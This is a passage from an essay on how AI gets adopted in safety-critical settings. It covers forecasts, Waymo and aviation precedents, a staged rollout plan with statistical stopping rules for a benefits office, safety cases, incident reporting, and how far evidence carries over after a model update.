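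*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the opposing argument that sufficiently capable systems could remove these obstacles themselves by adapting to each organisation, learning on the job and solving their own deployment problems. They could also produce evidence by writing formal proofs, running simulations and checking past cases. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which shows that people can adopt AI quickly when no one has to approve it, but this is weak evidence about how quickly it would be adopted for aircraft or medicines.

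The disagreement is narrower for high-stakes uses than for the economy as a whole. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but agrees with them that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas.

Forecasts of capability and forecasts of use are easy to confuse. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems outperform the best programmers by 2027. That is a claim about what models can do. Dated forecasts of high-stakes use are scarcer and mostly later:

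- EASA's roadmap puts the first AI that acts under a pilot's oversight at about 2035, and full autonomy after 2050.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that medical AI often needs three to five more years to reach widespread use after it matches human accuracy in research.
- The same report cites a forecast that driverless cars will still be limited in 2030.

AI could therefore outperform programmers by 2027 and still not fly passengers until after 2050.

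The precedents give each side some support, because "decades" fits the wait for a first permission better than the waits that follow. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and the public could first ride without a driver in 2020. Officials in some of the largest US cities still hesitate to allow Waymo, citing traffic disruption and lost jobs. More safety evidence would not settle those objections, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Once Phoenix had allowed the service, however, it grew from 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Twin-engine flights also spread much faster after the first extension.

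AI-made evidence has shortened the wait for trust most in mathematics, where a machine can check the result, and less for cars. In Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests take days instead of years, but they help only if simulated drivers behave like real ones, which people have to establish on the road. In medicine, no simulation could have replaced the MASAI trial's two-year wait for interval cancers. Trust can therefore plausibly be built quickly for proofs and for code with a good specification, but only slowly for uses where the harm takes months or years to appear.

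Waymo cites a later RAND study which found that releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That holds if the cars are slightly safer, which is very hard to show before release.

### Extending permission in stages

The solution is to grant limited permission, collect evidence from its use, and then decide whether to grant more. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulation that plans for this from the start, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews and requirements that change with the results. They also suggest that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability during pilots.

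*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for extending trust gradually. In its model, society learns about a dangerous and irreversible technology both by using it and by waiting. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later, and a limit that rises with the evidence works even if the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or how much risk it is willing to take.

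The benefits office could use five stages. The numbers are examples for this case, where a tolerable error rate might be 1%.

| Stage | Entry test | Stopping rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | At least 95% correct on 2,000 past claims kept out of its training | Much worse on live claims than on past ones | Head of the office |
| Advice, with an official reviewing every claim | No more errors than officials on 3,000 live claims | Officials miss more than a tenth of planted errors | Head of the office, with an outside evaluator |
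| Action within limits: approves simple claims, refuses none, and officials check each one afterwards | 300 simple claims in a row without an error | Any action outside the limits, or 8 errors in the first 300 decisions | The department that funds the office |
| Sampled review | At most 4 errors in 1,000 of those decisions | 10 errors in a monthly sample of 400 | An outside auditor with power to suspend |
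| Wider use, including refusals | A year of sampled review without a stop, then shadow operation on the new kinds of claim | The same monthly rule, with a separate sample for each kind of claim | The minister, after publishing the evidence |

Refusals come last because a family that wrongly loses its housing support may lose its home before it wins an appeal. As the possible harm grows, the decision also passes to people further from the project. Those who run a system usually have a reason to wait another month before stopping it, so someone else should have the power to stop it.

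Stopping the system need not end the project, since it can go back to the previous stage while its developers look for the cause. But this works only if officials can take over the claims again. An office that has dismissed its experienced staff, or let them lose practice, can't withdraw permission without leaving claimants unpaid.

### A stopping rule in numbers

During sampled review, officials check 400 random decisions a month and suspend the system if at least 10 are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample will contain four errors on average. The chance of 10 or more is about 0.8% in any one month, and the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 9%, so a good system will probably not be suspended by chance.

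Suppose an update raises the error rate to 3%. The officials would then find 12 errors on average, and the rule would have a 76% chance of suspending the system in the first month and a 94% chance of doing so by the end of the second. Suspension would take about 1.3 months on average. If the office decides 5,000 claims a month, the system would make 150 errors a month, or about 200 before it is suspended.

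A smaller sample takes less work to check, but it lets faults last longer. With 100 checks a month, the office could suspend the system at five errors without many false alarms. But a fault that caused a 3% error rate would reach that threshold in only 18% of months, so it would last about five and a half months on average and cause over 800 wrong decisions.

The rule also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they miss a third, an error rate of 3% looks like 2%, and the larger sample triggers a stop in only 28% of months. The office should therefore keep planting known errors.

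A monthly count is too slow for the worst failures, such as a batch of payments to the wrong people. The office needs a second rule for those, agreed in advance, under which a single case suspends the system at once.

### Safety cases

Before a system has a record of real use, someone has to argue that it is safe enough to start using. A safety case sets out that argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this system can approve simple claims with no more than 1% errors", then lists the hazards that could make the claim false, the measures against each hazard, and the evidence that those measures work. This structure lets a reader challenge a particular step. For instance, if the case relies on officials catching the system's mistakes, the reader can ask how many planted errors they caught.

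Waymo bases its releases on a safety case. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets criteria for each, and tests every new software version against those criteria before vehicles carry passengers with it. Crash statistics collected afterwards show whether the method works. Waymo writes the safety case itself, so the value of the case depends on how freely outsiders can examine it.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was about a year old. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for 30 years. They looked for documents to support that belief instead of looking for hazards.

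### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal hazards that the safety case missed, but they can't show whether a system is getting safer unless someone also records how much people use it. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 reports, which left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded 241 that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged or that lacked a usable description. Only 22% of the remaining 736 were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. The researchers consider this way of cleaning the data unsustainable as fleets grow.

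*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows that adjusting for mileage can reverse the apparent trend in driverless-car incidents. The number of incidents in its data rose very slightly over time, while the rate per million miles fell, although either trend could be chance. The rate is also rough, because the mileage covers only California and the incidents come from several places.

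An AI service should therefore report both its failures and its total number of decisions for each version of the model. Near misses are also worth collecting, because a record of completed decisions won't show that an official almost approved a bad AI recommendation. The US has run a confidential reporting system for pilots since 1976, on the principle that people will admit mistakes if they don't expect to be punished for them.

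### What survives a model update

Counting past successes as evidence for the future assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), makes this point about RAND's calculation. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company combines the miles because splitting the data would leave too little to analyse, and because most of them are recent. That is reasonable for judging its programme as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the newest version is as good as the previous one.

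Evidence about an output remains valid after any update to the model. A theorem that Lean has accepted remains proved, and tested code still passes its tests. Evidence about unchanged parts of the system mostly remains valid too, such as the proof of a run-time monitor, the list of hazards or the validated specification. Old test cases remain useful as long as the new model hasn't trained on them.

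An error rate measured on one model does not carry over to an updated version. Neither does the rate at which reviewers miss errors, because the new model may make mistakes they haven't learnt to recognise. A good record through several updates is some evidence that the developer tests its releases well, which justifies shortening the trial of the next release, but not skipping it.

A trial reveals a worse model sooner if it counts common events rather than rare ones. If a new version of Waymo's software doubled the rate of every kind of crash, the company would expect about 13 injury crashes instead of 7 over the first 10 million miles, which is enough to arouse suspicion and takes less than three weeks at the present pace. Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo's figures imply only about three such crashes in 271 million miles, so a doubling would mean six over the same distance, and that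 could go unnoticed for more than a year. The benefits office has the same problem with evictions, so it should watch its count of ordinary errors most closely in the weeks after an update. After a major update, it should return the system to shadow operation, where a few thousand claims will reveal a large decline in performance before it affects anyone.
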